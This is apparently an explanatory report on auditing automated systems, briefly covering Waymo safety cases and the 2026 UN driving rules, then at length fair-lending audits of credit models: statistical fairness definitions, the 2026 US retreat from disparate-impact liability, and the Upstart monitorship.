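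Waymo evaluates each new software release against acceptance criteria before deployment and later uses crash statistics to check that process. This is sensible, but although outsiders can examine the crash record closely, most of the evidence Waymo uses to decide whether to release new software is inside the company.

Consumer Reports warned NHTSA that without independent assessment, safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations". The risk is greatest in the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles and the regulator mostly investigates vehicles already on the road. A reviewer needs the underlying test results and the freedom to order more tests, because reading the safety case alone can show whether its argument is coherent but not whether it is true.

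### What the UN rules ask of an auditor

The UN rules of June 2026 consist of two closely related texts that make the safety case central to regulation. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that use type approval. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 can also apply in countries that let manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, sets out the requirements as they stood in draft. A manufacturer must have a safety management system, meaning procedures for finding and controlling hazards from development until after deployment, and internal and external auditors must check it periodically. The regulator assesses whether the manufacturer's test methods, including its simulators, are credible, and examines the safety case. It can demand demonstrations, audits or further tests. After deployment, the manufacturer must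 monitor its cars, investigate safety problems and report them to the authorities. The cars must also carry a device that records safety data.

An auditor can combine a process audit with a system audit, which avoids relying on any one kind of evidence. Gardner (2026) notes in *UN automated driving regulation* that manufacturers have to combine simulation, controlled testing and real-world data because no single method is sufficient.

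The rules for the driving itself are much less precise. Under one provision, the car's behaviour "shall not cause a collision", but the draft had no numerical performance thresholds. A co-chair of the drafting group said in March that the texts rely less on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria than on safety management, the safety case and monitoring, according to the meeting report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The benchmark driver is also partly up to the manufacturer. A proposed amendment in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would have each manufacturer explain how it applies the "competent and careful" standard, without presuming any approach is better than another.

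This flexibility suits a technology that changes quickly, but two competent authorities could reach different verdicts on the same evidence. This could be serious because Regulation No. 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement under which countries recognise one another's approvals, so a manufacturer might take its car to whichever authority is least strict. The European Commission proposed two improvements in October. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it proposed harmonising the provisions on auditing safety management systems and requiring an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet.

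Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the text on 30 July, and it will take effect unless more than a fifth of the countries in the agreement object within six months. The earliest date is therefore late January 2027, although UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) had reported a wait of roughly a month. The detailed guidance for authorities is still a draft.

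The global technical regulation does not automatically change national law. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each country that is party to the underlying agreement is expected to start incorporating some or all of the text, but it can decline if it explains why. Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the text into its own regulations, though the text may influence what American regulators regard as good evidence. The FIA, an international federation of motoring organisations, welcomed the UN rules but cautioned in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) that they are a beginning and do not definitively validate the technology.

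### An outside audit of Waymo

Waymo reports that an independent third party has audited its remote assistance programme, in which staff give a car extra information when it meets a confusing situation. The auditor found that the programme follows industry best practice and that the cars count as autonomous despite this help.

Waymo's remote support service is worth auditing, because bad advice from a remote worker could send a car the wrong way. But the audit covered only that service, so it can't establish that Waymo's cars are safe overall or whether they recognise a closed lane on their own. Best practice is also defined by what other companies in a young industry do, and a programme could meet it without anyone knowing how often remote advice leads to harm.

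California could require a more demanding test, since its freeway restriction will last until Waymo demonstrates that it has corrected the problem. The state could have an outside auditor design construction closures that Waymo has not seen, run them on a track with the software the company intends to use, and publish the results before the cars return to the freeway.

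## What does "fair" mean for a credit model?

A credit model estimates how likely an applicant is to default, or fail to repay a loan. A lender uses the estimate to decide whether to lend and at what interest rate. People disagree about how a lender should treat groups whose members default at different rates, whereas nearly everyone wants self-driving cars to crash less. Lawyers use two main definitions of discrimination. In 2026, American federal agencies abandoned one of them for most consumer credit, which changed what an auditor in the United States has to look for.

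### Two kinds of discrimination

Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. A lender does this if it demands a higher income from women than from men, or if it deliberately uses a stand-in for the characteristic. The US Justice Department, in *Whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act Creates Disparate-Impact Liability* (2026), gives the example of an employer who targets workers with a certain pension status, assuming they are older.

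Disparate impact, also called the effects test, concerns neutral rules that disadvantage a protected group more than others without sufficient justification. Suppose a lender refuses all mortgages below $100,000, and this excludes far more Black applicants than white ones because Black applicants tend to be buying cheaper homes. Even if nobody at the lender intended this, the rule is lawful under the effects test only if it meets a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet as well in a less disparate way. The lender might show that small mortgages lose money because they cost as much to process as large ones, but this defence is much weaker if a modest fee would cover the cost.

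The distinction matters for AI because a model can learn to use a stand-in for a trait such as race without anyone choosing it. A lender may leave race out of the data, but an applicant's postcode, surname or shopping habits can carry much of the same information. If the model learns to penalise a combination of these, the effect on applicants may be the same as if a prejudiced manager had chosen it, but a law that covers only intentional discrimination would treat the two cases very differently.

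### Three statistical definitions

Imagine that 1,000 people from each of two groups apply for the same loan. In group A, 100 would default if they received it. The model refuses 100 people, of whom 60 would default. In group B, 300 would default, and the model refuses 300 people, of whom 180 would default. (A real lender never learns what the people it refused would have done, which makes testing harder.)

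Each statistical definition of fairness requires some probability to be the same in both groups.

| Definition | Probability that must be equal | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal approval rates | P(approved) | 900/1,000 = 90% | 700/1,000 = 70% |
| Equal error rates: good payers | P(refused, given would repay) | 40/900 = 4.4% | 120/700 = 17.1% |
| Equal error rates: defaulters | P(approved, given would default) | 40/100 = 40% | 120/300 = 40% |
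| Equal predictive value | P(would default, given refused) | 60/100 = 60% | 180/300 = 60% |

The model has equal predictive value, because a refusal is right 60% of the time in both groups. Its approval rates are unequal, at 90% for group A and 70% for group B. The adverse impact ratio, which is B's rate divided by A's, is 0.78, just under the 0.8 threshold traditionally used as a warning sign in American discrimination cases. The model also fails to equalise error rates, which requires both kinds of error to match. It misses the same share of defaulters in each group, but it refuses people who would have repaid nearly four times as often in group B as in group A.

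The lender can truthfully tell a regulator that its refusals are equally reliable for both groups, but good payers in group B can still correctly object that the model wrongly refuses them far more often than good payers in the other group.

### Why no adjustment satisfies everyone

People had this argument about criminal justice before they had it about credit. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica examined COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. They found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white defendants who did not reoffend to have been labelled high risk. The program's developer replied that a high-risk label was about equally accurate for both groups.

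Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both findings could be true and that the first followed from the second. In the data, 51% of Black defendants reoffended, compared with 39% of white defendants. When groups differ in this way, a tool with equal predictive value can't normally have equal error rates as well. Her formula, put in terms of credit, is:

share of good payers refused = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − v) / v] × (1 − m)

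Here p is the share of the group who would default, v is the predictive value of a refusal, and m is the share of defaulters the model misses. Group A has 100 defaulters and 900 good payers. The model misses 40% of the defaulters, so it refuses 60. With a predictive value of 60%, it also refuses 40 good payers, or 4.4% of them. In group B, v and m are the same but p is 30% instead of 10%, so the model refuses 17.1% of good payers. If v and m are equal across the groups but p differs, the share of good payers refused must differ too.

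This formula applies to a yes-or-no decision. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved a related result for models that give each person a probability of default. It considered calibrated scores: in each group, for example, 20% of the people who score 20% default. It also required the average score of people who repay to be the same in both groups, and the same for people who default.

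We can write those averages as x for good payers and y for defaulters. Because the score is calibrated, each group's average score equals its default rate, so 0.9x + 0.1y = 0.1 in group A and 0.7x + 0.3y = 0.3 in group B. The only solution is x = 0 and y = 1. The model would therefore have to give every good payer a score of zero and every defaulter a score of 100%, which no credit model can do.

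### When the conflict is small or absent

If the groups default at the same rate, a model can meet all the conditions in both results. If the rates are close, the conflict is minor. With default rates of 10% and 11%, the example's model would refuse 4.4% of good payers in one group and 4.9% in the other, and an auditor might reasonably accept that difference.

Perfect prediction also removes the conflict between equal predictive value and equal error rates. For a yes-or-no decision, it is enough that the model refuses only people who would default and misses the same share of defaulters in each group. Suppose it refused 60 people in group A and 180 in group B, all of whom would default. It would refuse no good payers and miss 40% of defaulters in each group. It would not meet the stricter conditions for scores, because 4.3% of approved borrowers in group A would default, compared with 14.6%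 in group B.

Accuracy does not produce equal approval rates, though. A perfect model would refuse exactly the 100 defaulters in group A and the 300 in group B, so its adverse impact ratio would still be 0.78. That ratio is better treated as a reason to investigate than as proof of a faulty model, because an auditor who took it as proof would fail a model that makes no mistakes.

A lender can also give up one of the conditions, such as catching the same share of defaulters in both groups. It could then keep a predictive value of 60% and refuse only 4.4% of good payers in each group. In group B, it would refuse about 78 people instead of 300, but about 253 of the 922 it approved would default, which would be bad for the lender and for many of the borrowers.

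A lender could also equalise error rates by treating group A worse. If the model refused another 114 good payers in group A, both groups would have an error rate of 17.1%. Nobody in group B would be better off, and only 28% of refusals in group A would be correct. Equality between groups is therefore a poor threshold by itself. An auditor should report each group's error rate as well as the gap, so that closing the gap this way doesn't count as an improvement.

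The mathematics doesn't show which definition a lender should adopt. Chouldechova stresses that fairness is a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one. The choice depends largely on why the groups default at different rates. If lenders have charged people in group B more interest, and this has made them default more often, a model trained on those records will put later applicants from the group at a disadvantage too. If people in group B default more because their incomes are lower or less secure, approving more of them without changing the loan may leave them with debts they can't repay. Default rates alone can't distinguish these explanations.

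### The effects test leaves Regulation B

American law has never required lenders to equalise any of these statistics. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 prohibited discrimination by sex and marital status. Congress added race, religion, age and other characteristics in 1976, and in 1977 the Federal Reserve Board wrote the effects test into Regulation B, which implements the Act. Under that test, a gap in approval rates could start a legal case, but the lender could still justify the gap.

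The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which now administers Regulation B, removed the effects test in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026). Since 21 July 2026, the regulation has stated that the Act "does not provide that the 'effects test' applies". A lender can still violate the Act by using neutral criteria that work as stand-ins for a protected characteristic, if it designed or applied them intending to advantage or disadvantage people on that basis.

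Other federal bodies have taken the same position, following an executive order by President Trump in April 2025. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which supervises many banks, deleted disparate impact from its examination manual that August (OBA, *Disparate impact deleted from FDIC exam manual*, 2025). In June 2026 the Justice Department advised the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer-protection agency, that the credit act covers only intentional discrimination. The FTC announced in August that it would no longer bring disparate-impact claims in any context, though it will still pursue disparate treatment (*Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims*).

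This changes the evidence an auditor needs as well as the legal standard. The effects test starts with outcomes, which an auditor can measure from a lender's records. Disparate treatment depends on the lender's reasons, so the auditor also needs design documents, emails and interviews to find out why the lender chose or kept an input. However, the Justice Department accepts that a disparity can sometimes suggest intent.

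The hardest case is a lender that discovers its model has learned a stand-in for race and keeps using it because the stand-in predicts default. The bureau's wording covers stand-ins used with discriminatory intention, but it is unclear how strongly a lender's knowledge of the stand-in would count as evidence of that intention. Industry groups asked the bureau to confirm that statistical imbalances alone can't establish disparate treatment, and the bureau left the question to the courts. A lender might keep testing so that it can fix such a problem, or it might cynically decide that not testing is safer.

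### The bureau's reasons and the critics' replies

The bureau argues mainly from the text of the credit act. In a 2015 case, *Inclusive Communities*, the Supreme Court held that a discrimination law must cover disparate impact if its text refers to the consequences of actions as well as people's mindset, and if that interpretation fits the law's purpose. The Fair Housing Act meets this condition because it makes it illegal to refuse to sell or rent a home, or to "otherwise make unavailable" a home, because of race. The credit act prohibits discrimination "on the basis of" race and has no similar phrase about consequences. The bureau says the Federal Reserve had relied only on congressional committee reports and neglected the words of the statute.

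Those reports do favour the critics. A 1976 Senate report said that courts and agencies were free to look at the effects of a creditor's practices, and referred to *Griggs*, the 1971 employment case that established disparate impact. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group, adds in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026) that the Supreme Court used the phrase "on the basis of" in *Griggs*, which was decided three years before Congress wrote the credit act.

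Another part of *Inclusive Communities* gives critics a stronger textual argument. The Court also applied disparate impact to the Fair Housing Act's section on property loans, which, like the credit act, has no phrase about consequences. The bureau replies that this section exempts property appraisers who consider factors other than race, sex and so on, and that the exemption would be pointless if neutral factors could never lead to liability. The credit act has no such exemption, so the distinction is reasonable, but the bureau concedes in a footnote that Congress added the exemption well after it first passed the section.

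The credit act's wording is less clear than the bureau suggests. Two federal appeals courts had found that the act covers disparate impact and two more had assumed that it does, although the bureau points out that none of them analysed the wording closely. In 2018 the Justice Department advised the bureau that the broader interpretation was reasonable. It now reaches the opposite conclusion, partly because the legal question has changed. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that courts should no longer defer to an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous law, so the department now looks for the single best interpretation, and courts do not have to accept the bureau's.

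The bureau also fears that lenders worried about liability under the effects test will consider race when they design their policies, or avoid new methods that could expand credit. It thinks the test could burden AI developers in particular, and that pressure to balance outcomes between racial groups may violate the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. The FTC adds that because almost every policy affects groups differently, the test gives enforcement agencies too much choice over whom to pursue.

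Opponents answered that the bureau had given no examples of lenders behaving this way. They also argued that credit is unlike university admissions, where a place for one applicant means one fewer for others. They thought the test was especially important for AI models, where intent is hard to prove.

The bureau's fear is most convincing if a lender responds to a gap by setting a more lenient cut-off for group B. That would be disparate treatment, since two people with the same score could get different decisions depending on their group. The fear is less convincing if the lender finds better information, such as records of rent payments, and uses it for everybody. If that let the model identify 60 more of group B's good payers without missing any more defaulters, the share of good payers refused in that group would fall from 17.1% to 8.6%, and everyone would still face the same rule. The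 bureau might still object that the lender looked for the information because of race. But the old test allowed a business justification so that lenders would not have to approve people who would not repay.

The bureau's answer to those who find the result harmful is that Congress made the choice and an agency can't override it. That is a good answer if the bureau's reading of the statute is right, but it isn't evidence that a ban on intentional discrimination is enough to protect applicants from a model that has no intentions.

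Two lawsuits seek to overturn the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance filed the first in Washington in May 2026, and argues that the bureau broke the law on how agencies make rules and misread the credit act. The National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community developers filed the second on 29 October, as Rouzer (2026) describes in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. NCLC represents the plaintiffs in the October case, so its account of the rule also comes from a party's lawyers.

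### Where lenders still face the effects test

The Fair Housing Act still covers disparate impact in mortgages and other loans secured on a home. The federal housing department proposed in January 2026 to repeal its disparate-impact regulation, but an agency can't overturn the Supreme Court's interpretation of a statute. Unlike the credit act, the housing act covers disability and families with children but not age, so it wouldn't help an older applicant challenge a mortgage model's effect on older people.

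For other loans, much depends on the state. NCLC lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among those with strong laws. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that a disparate impact may be unlawful there. The Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike down New Jersey's new rule on disparate impact, arguing that the rule pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices that federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

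| Type of loan | Intentional discrimination | Unjustified effects on a protected group |
|---|---|---|
| Mortgage or other loan secured on a home | Credit act and Fair Housing Act | Fair Housing Act, plus some state laws |
| Car loan or credit card, in a state with an effects test | Credit act and state law | State law |
| Car loan or credit card, in a state without one | Credit act | No protection, unless a court rejects the bureau's interpretation |

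A lender that uses one car loan model nationwide therefore has a practical reason to keep measuring disparate impact. An audit report should name the law and the type of loan it covers, because "complies with fair lending law" could mean different things in different states.

### True reasons and correct data

A refused applicant usually cannot calculate error rates for a group. They are more likely to want to know why the lender refused them and whether its information was right. Regulation B requires lenders to give reasons for a refusal, and the 2026 rule did not change that requirement.

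An audit should verify that the reasons a lender gives for a decision are the ones that led to it. Suppose a lender tells an applicant that she has made too many recent applications for credit. An auditor can run the model again with fewer applications and everything else unchanged. If her score barely moves, but rises sharply when the auditor enters a longer employment history instead, the lender has given her the wrong reason. She might spend a year avoiding new credit and be refused again. The auditor should also test combinations of changes, because two changes that don't help alone can together lead to approval.

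Data accuracy is a separate property. If a credit file contains someone else's missed payment, the applicant may get an accurate explanation of a mistaken refusal. Group statistics will hardly change, since one wrongly refused person in group A changes its approval rate by only a tenth of a percentage point. The auditor has to check a sample of files against original records and see whether the lender reconsiders an application after correcting an error.

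Colorado has moved towards these individual protections. Its 2024 AI law would have required lenders and other users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, including unjustified effects on protected groups. In May 2026 the state replaced it with a narrower law that takes effect on 1 January 2027. When an automated system contributes materially to a refusal, the applicant will be able to get an explanation, correct wrong personal data and ask for a human review. These rights help applicants with errors in their files, but they do much less for the good payers in group B, whose data may be correct and who can't tell from their own refusals that the model makes more mistakes about their group.

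### Sound forecasts

A bank supervisor worries instead that a bank will lend too much to people who can't repay and then run short of money. The supervisor wants default forecasts to be accurate, including when the economy changes.

A model can be accurate on average but wrong about each group. In the example, the lender approves 1,600 people and 160 default, so a forecast of 10% would be right overall. But the default rate is 4.4% among approved borrowers in group A and 17.1% in group B. If three-quarters of next year's approved borrowers came from group B, about 14% would default, and a lender relying on the 10% forecast would have set aside too little for its losses. The supervisor and the fairness auditor would both want results by group, though for different reasons.

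They might disagree about the remedy. Adding group membership to the model would improve its forecasts, but using race or sex this way would be disparate treatment. Congress made a limited exception for age in the credit act. A scoring system may consider age if the system is based on data and is "demonstrably and statistically sound", but it may not count old age against an applicant. Because a system must be sound to use age at all, an auditor can't assess its fairness without also checking its forecasts.

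### The European Union's list

The EU's AI Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those that detect fraud. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, examine training data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, keep technical documentation, allow for human oversight, and ensure appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Lenders must assess a credit system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it. People significantly affected by a decision can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role in it.

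The EU has postponed the start of these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Existing discrimination law still applies, including its ban on indirect discrimination, the European counterpart of disparate impact. The AI Act sets no maximum gap between groups. A European lender that used the model in the example could document both error rates and still have to persuade a court that refusing 17.1% of one group's good payers and 4.4% of the other's was justified.

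## How can an auditor test whether a credit model is fair?

A fair-lending audit usually has five steps. The auditor finds out or estimates which group each applicant belongs to, compares the groups' outcomes, and checks whether any input acts as a stand-in for a protected characteristic. The auditor then tests how well the model predicts default, and looks for another model that would serve the lender about as well with a smaller gap in outcomes between groups.

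*Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022), by the American law firm Relman Colfax, is one of the few public accounts of these steps being applied to a working model. Upstart is an online platform that uses machine learning to assess and price personal loans for banks. In 2020 two advocacy groups, the Student Borrower Protection Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, raised concerns that Upstart's use of education data could disadvantage applicants of colour. Upstart and the two groups appointed Relman Colfax as an independent monitor, and the firm published four reports between 2021 and 2024.

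### Estimating race and sex

Outside the mortgage market, American lenders usually have no record of an applicant's race or sex. Upstart estimated sex from first names, and race from surnames and addresses, using a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. Relman Colfax used these estimates in its tests.

The method starts with the racial mix of people who share the applicant's surname and adjusts it for where the applicant lives. Suppose half the people with the applicant's surname are Black and half are white. Suppose 3 in every 10,000 Black Americans live in the applicant's neighbourhood, compared with 1 in every 10,000 white Americans. The odds that the applicant is Black are 0.5 × 3 to 0.5 × 1, or 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. The calculation assumes that surname and neighbourhood are unrelated within each racial group.

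Relman Colfax counted an applicant with an estimated 75% chance of being Black and 25% chance of being white as 0.75 of a Black applicant and 0.25 of a white one. A cruder approach assigns people to a group only when the probability passes a cut-off, such as 80%. That would exclude this applicant and many others from mixed neighbourhoods, whose finances may differ from those of people in segregated ones.

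Fractional counting can still understate a gap. Suppose a lender approves 90% of white applicants and 70% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.78. Half the applicants have names and addresses that imply an 80% chance of being Black, and the other half a 20% chance. If each race's approval rate is the same in both halves, the lender approves 74% of the first half and 86% of the second. Fractional counting then estimates approval rates of 76.4% for Black applicants and 83.6% for white ones, a ratio of 0.91. The estimate is reliable only if applicants of different races with the same surname and neighbourhood have the same chance of approval, which is part of what the auditor is trying to find out. A lender that also sells mortgages could check the method on mortgage applicants whose race it knows.

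Estimates of applicants' race are less accurate for some groups. Relman Colfax considered them too unreliable to test outcomes for American Indian, Alaskan Native or multiracial applicants, so its audit doesn't show whether the model treats those applicants fairly.

### Comparing outcomes

Relman Colfax compared approvals using the adverse impact ratio and treated a ratio below 0.90 as a reason to investigate if chance was unlikely to explain it. It chose a stricter threshold than the traditional 0.8 partly because a lender can change and retest an automated model fairly easily. For interest rates, it divided the difference between two groups' average rates by the standard deviation across all applicants, and used a threshold of 0.30. If one group paid 20% on average, another paid 18%, and the standard deviation was 8 percentage points, the result would be 0.25, which is below the threshold.

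An auditor needs to compare both approval rates and interest rates between groups, because a bank's pricing policy can move a gap from one to the other. A bank with a low maximum interest rate refuses applicants the model considers risky, while a bank with a high maximum lends to them at a higher rate.

At Upstart, the approval ratio for Black applicants was below 0.90, but no group's interest rates crossed the threshold. The company called such gaps "an industry-wide challenge driven by decades of racial inequities", according to National Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*. Relman Colfax did not treat the approval gap as proof of a violation. ACPR (2026), the French banking supervisor, also separates disparity from discrimination, and considers discrimination a judgement about norms and context.

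The result also depends on whether the auditor compares all applicants or only similar ones. New York's inquiry into the Apple Card, a credit card issued by Goldman Sachs, relied on comparing similar applicants. In November 2019 a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that his credit limit was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. The New York State Department of Financial Services interviewed people who had complained and ran a regression, a statistical comparison that can adjust for other differences, on data from nearly 400,000 New York applicants. Its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) concluded that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes, and found no evidence of intentional discrimination or unlawful disparate impact.

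The couples who complained often had different credit histories, for example because only one spouse's name was on the mortgage. Goldman Sachs could explain its decisions to the regulator, which nevertheless criticised the bank for leaving customers confused and making them wait six months to appeal against a credit limit.

Comparing similar applicants is a good way to find out whether a lender treats women and men differently, but it is a weaker test for disparate impact. Suppose a model penalises people who have no mortgage in their own name, and more wives than husbands lack one. A comparison of women and men with the same mortgage history would show no gap, however large the penalty. Relman Colfax did not adjust for such inputs because a legitimate input may still have a less discriminatory substitute. An auditor should report the gap with and without these adjustments.

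### Looking for stand-ins

Lawyers often call an input a close proxy if it helps the model solely or largely because it correlates with a protected characteristic. Relman Colfax tested for this in two stages.

It first trained separate models to guess a borrower's sex or age group from Upstart's inputs. It scored them with F1, a number from 0 to 1 that combines the share of a model's positive guesses that are right with the share of real cases it finds.

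| Characteristic | F1 from random guessing | Best F1 from Upstart's inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.649 | 0.748 |
| Aged 62 or over | 0.062 | 0.557 |

The firm considered the improvement for sex too small to matter, but the inputs clearly revealed a lot about age. It then retrained Upstart's model on younger borrowers alone and on older borrowers alone, with and without the inputs that revealed most about age, such as the year of the applicant's latest degree. If such an input still improves predictions when everyone is under 62, it must do more than separate older people from younger ones. Removing the inputs made a small but statistically significant difference, and the firm concluded that they were not just stand-ins for age.

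That conclusion is narrower than the usual definition, because an input could get most of its value from age and still pass. The method also can't detect a proxy that the model creates by combining several harmless-looking inputs. Relman Colfax acknowledged this and did not claim to have ruled out proxies.

An input can also pass this test and have a disparate impact. Until 2017, one of the models used by Earnest, a student loan company, included the average default rate at the applicant's college. Massachusetts alleged that this penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, 2025) reports that Earnest paid $2.5 million to settle a case that included this allegation. A college's default rate may well help predict whether its students repay, so the test for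 stand-ins might not flag it. But a lender that uses it is judging applicants partly by the records of other people who went to the same college.

The Massachusetts Attorney General's settlement with Earnest, an *Assurance of Discontinuance*, also alleges that the company never tested its models for disparate impact and designed one of them to replicate earlier, arbitrary lending decisions. It further alleges that staff sometimes gave applicants the wrong reason for a refusal because the right one was missing from a drop-down menu. Earnest denied the allegations and settled without a trial. It must now test its models every year and keep an inventory of their data, parameters and test results, which would give a later auditor much better evidence.

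### Testing the forecasts

The simplest test of a forecast uses loans left out of the model's training data. A common measure is AUC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher risk score than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

An auditor should calculate AUC for each group and compare forecast default rates with actual ones. If a model forecasts that 20% of a group's borrowers will default and only 12% do, it is overestimating their risk, and the lender is probably charging them too much. A model can also be right about a group on average but useless for identifying the good payers in it, for example if it gives everyone in the group a 30% risk.

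Caro, Gillis and Nelson (2024), in *Modernizing Fair Lending*, argue that regulators have focused on approval rates and interest rates and neglected differences in how accurately models identify creditworthy people across groups. Their criticism is persuasive because a lender can close an accuracy gap by collecting better information about the group it understands least. Comparing approval rates is still useful, since a model can be equally accurate for two groups and still rely on an input that a less harmful one could replace.

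### The applicants who never got a loan

All these accuracy tests are seriously flawed because nobody knows whether refused applicants would have repaid. In the earlier example of two groups of 1,000 applicants, the lender refused 300 people in group B and approved 700, of whom 580 repaid. The share of group B's good payers that the model refused could be anywhere from 0%, if all 300 would have defaulted, to 34% (300 of 880), if all 300 would have repaid. For group A, the range is 0% to 10%. The ranges overlap, so the lender's records can't show which group's good payers the model refuses more often.

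The problem also affects training. Relman Colfax had repayment data only for applicants Upstart had approved who then accepted a loan. If an older model had wrongly refused a certain kind of applicant, the data would contain few examples to correct the mistake, and both the current model and any proposed replacement could repeat it.

A lender could learn more by approving a few refused applicants at random. Suppose it lent to 30 of the 300 in group B and 12 repaid. The best estimate would be that 120 of the 300 were good payers, with a 95% range of roughly 67 to 173. The share of good payers refused would then be between 10% and 23%, a much narrower range than before. But 18 people would have defaulted, which could damage their credit records, so the loans should be small. Credit reports are a cheaper alternative because they show whether refused applicants repaid other lenders. However,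 those loans may have had different terms, and the reports don't show how people whom every lender refused would have repaid.

### Searching for a less discriminatory model

Many models can predict default about equally well but lead to different people being refused, because the inputs contain overlapping information. To search for a less discriminatory alternative, the tester trains many models with different inputs and settings, discards those that predict too poorly, and compares the gaps between groups in the rest.

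Relman Colfax used this method on Upstart's model. The firm also excluded any candidate model that would create a substantial new gap for another group or worsen an existing one. Most candidates failed because they were too inaccurate or didn't improve the approval ratios. The firm closely examined two of the remaining models.

| Change from Upstart's existing model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
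| Prediction error | 4.8 points higher | 15.3 points higher |
| Applicants accepting a loan | 3.7% more | 10.5% more |
| Expected profit for lenders and investors | 3.6% lower | 12.2% lower |

Both models improved the approval ratio for Black applicants, and Model 4 raised every tested group to at least 0.90. Upstart would have earned more in fees with either model because it would have arranged more loans, but its lenders and investors might have earned less. The estimates may exaggerate that drop in earnings because they are based on the false assumption that the existing model's forecasts are accurate. Model 2 identified defaulters practically as well as the existing model. Its higher error was on a measure that also covers early repayment, which deprives investors of interest.

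In principle, a search could find a much better model. The model in the two-group example makes 320 mistakes, counting the good payers it refuses and the defaulters it approves. A model that approved every good payer, along with 200 of group B's defaulters, would approve 900 people in each group and make 200 mistakes. But no lender has the information to build that model. How much a search can achieve in practice depends on the data, and an unsuccessful search doesn't prove that no better model exists.

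A successful search can also mislead, because the best candidate may have scored well by chance. Suppose 1,000 candidates all have a true approval ratio of 0.80, and each measurement has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.02. The best measured ratio would be about 0.86. An auditor should therefore measure the winner again on applicants whose data wasn't used in the search, preferably more recent ones.

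Relman Colfax ran a related test on later loans. It trained a baseline model and a less discriminatory alternative on loans made before December 2018. The alternative's error was 8.9 points higher than the baseline's on other loans from the same period, but only 0.4 points higher on loans from early 2019, where the alternative did better in two of the five subsets. This suggests that a loss of accuracy in development may largely disappear in use. But the firm had used data up to 2021 to choose which inputs to remove, so the later loans were not entirely new to the alternative. The test also compared only accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the smaller racial gap lasted.

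### A study of 20,000 applications

*Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (Alcarva, 2026) found that changing how a model learns can reduce a gap in approval rates with a modest loss of accuracy. The gap was between a group marginalised by ethnicity and social position and other applicants. The study used 20,000 applications to a digital lender in southern Europe, and 15.2% of the loans defaulted within a year.

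| Model | AUC | Approval ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Simple model (logistic regression) | 0.734 | 0.67 |
| Neural network | 0.792 | 0.58 |
| After adversarial debiasing | 0.765 | 0.84 |

The simple model used no sensitive characteristics, but its approval rate for good payers was still 16.5 percentage points lower in the marginalised group. The neural network was more accurate but had a wider gap. Adversarial debiasing trains a model alongside a second one, which is trained to detect group differences in the first model's results, and penalises the first when the second succeeds. A simpler method, reweighing, raised the ratio to 0.85 and lowered AUC by 0.011.

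Reweighing gives training records different weights so that default is no longer related to group. In the two-group example, 20% of all applicants would default. If default were unrelated to group, each group would have 200 defaulters, but group A has 100 and group B has 300. Each defaulter in group A therefore counts double, and each defaulter in group B counts as two-thirds. The method can improve the ratio, but a model trained this way may underestimate the risk in group B. The lender might have to correct its forecasts before deciding how much to set aside for losses.

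Alcarva concludes that the trade-off between fairness and accuracy is weaker than people assume. That is reasonable for the one lender studied, but it may not hold for others, and repayment records from accepted applicants can't show how refused applicants would have behaved. AUC measures how well a model ranks applicants, so it doesn't show how much money a lender would lose by switching models. A ratio of 0.85 would pass the traditional 0.8 threshold but fail the one used for Upstart.

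### How much accuracy must a lender give up?

Under the effects test, a lender had to consider an alternative that could "reasonably" achieve its purpose as well as the existing model. Relman Colfax and Upstart never agreed on what that meant. According to Relman Colfax's final report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), Upstart accepted nearly all the firm's other recommendations but rejected its method for deciding when an alternative was accurate enough.

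An invented example shows why they disagreed. Suppose the existing model has errors of 90, 100, 110, 120 and 130 on five sets of loans, and the alternative's errors are 5 points higher on each. The existing model's average error is 110, with a standard error of about 7. Relman Colfax would accept the alternative because its average error, 115, is within the existing model's plausible range. Upstart, which compares the models set by set, would reject the alternative because it is worse on all five.

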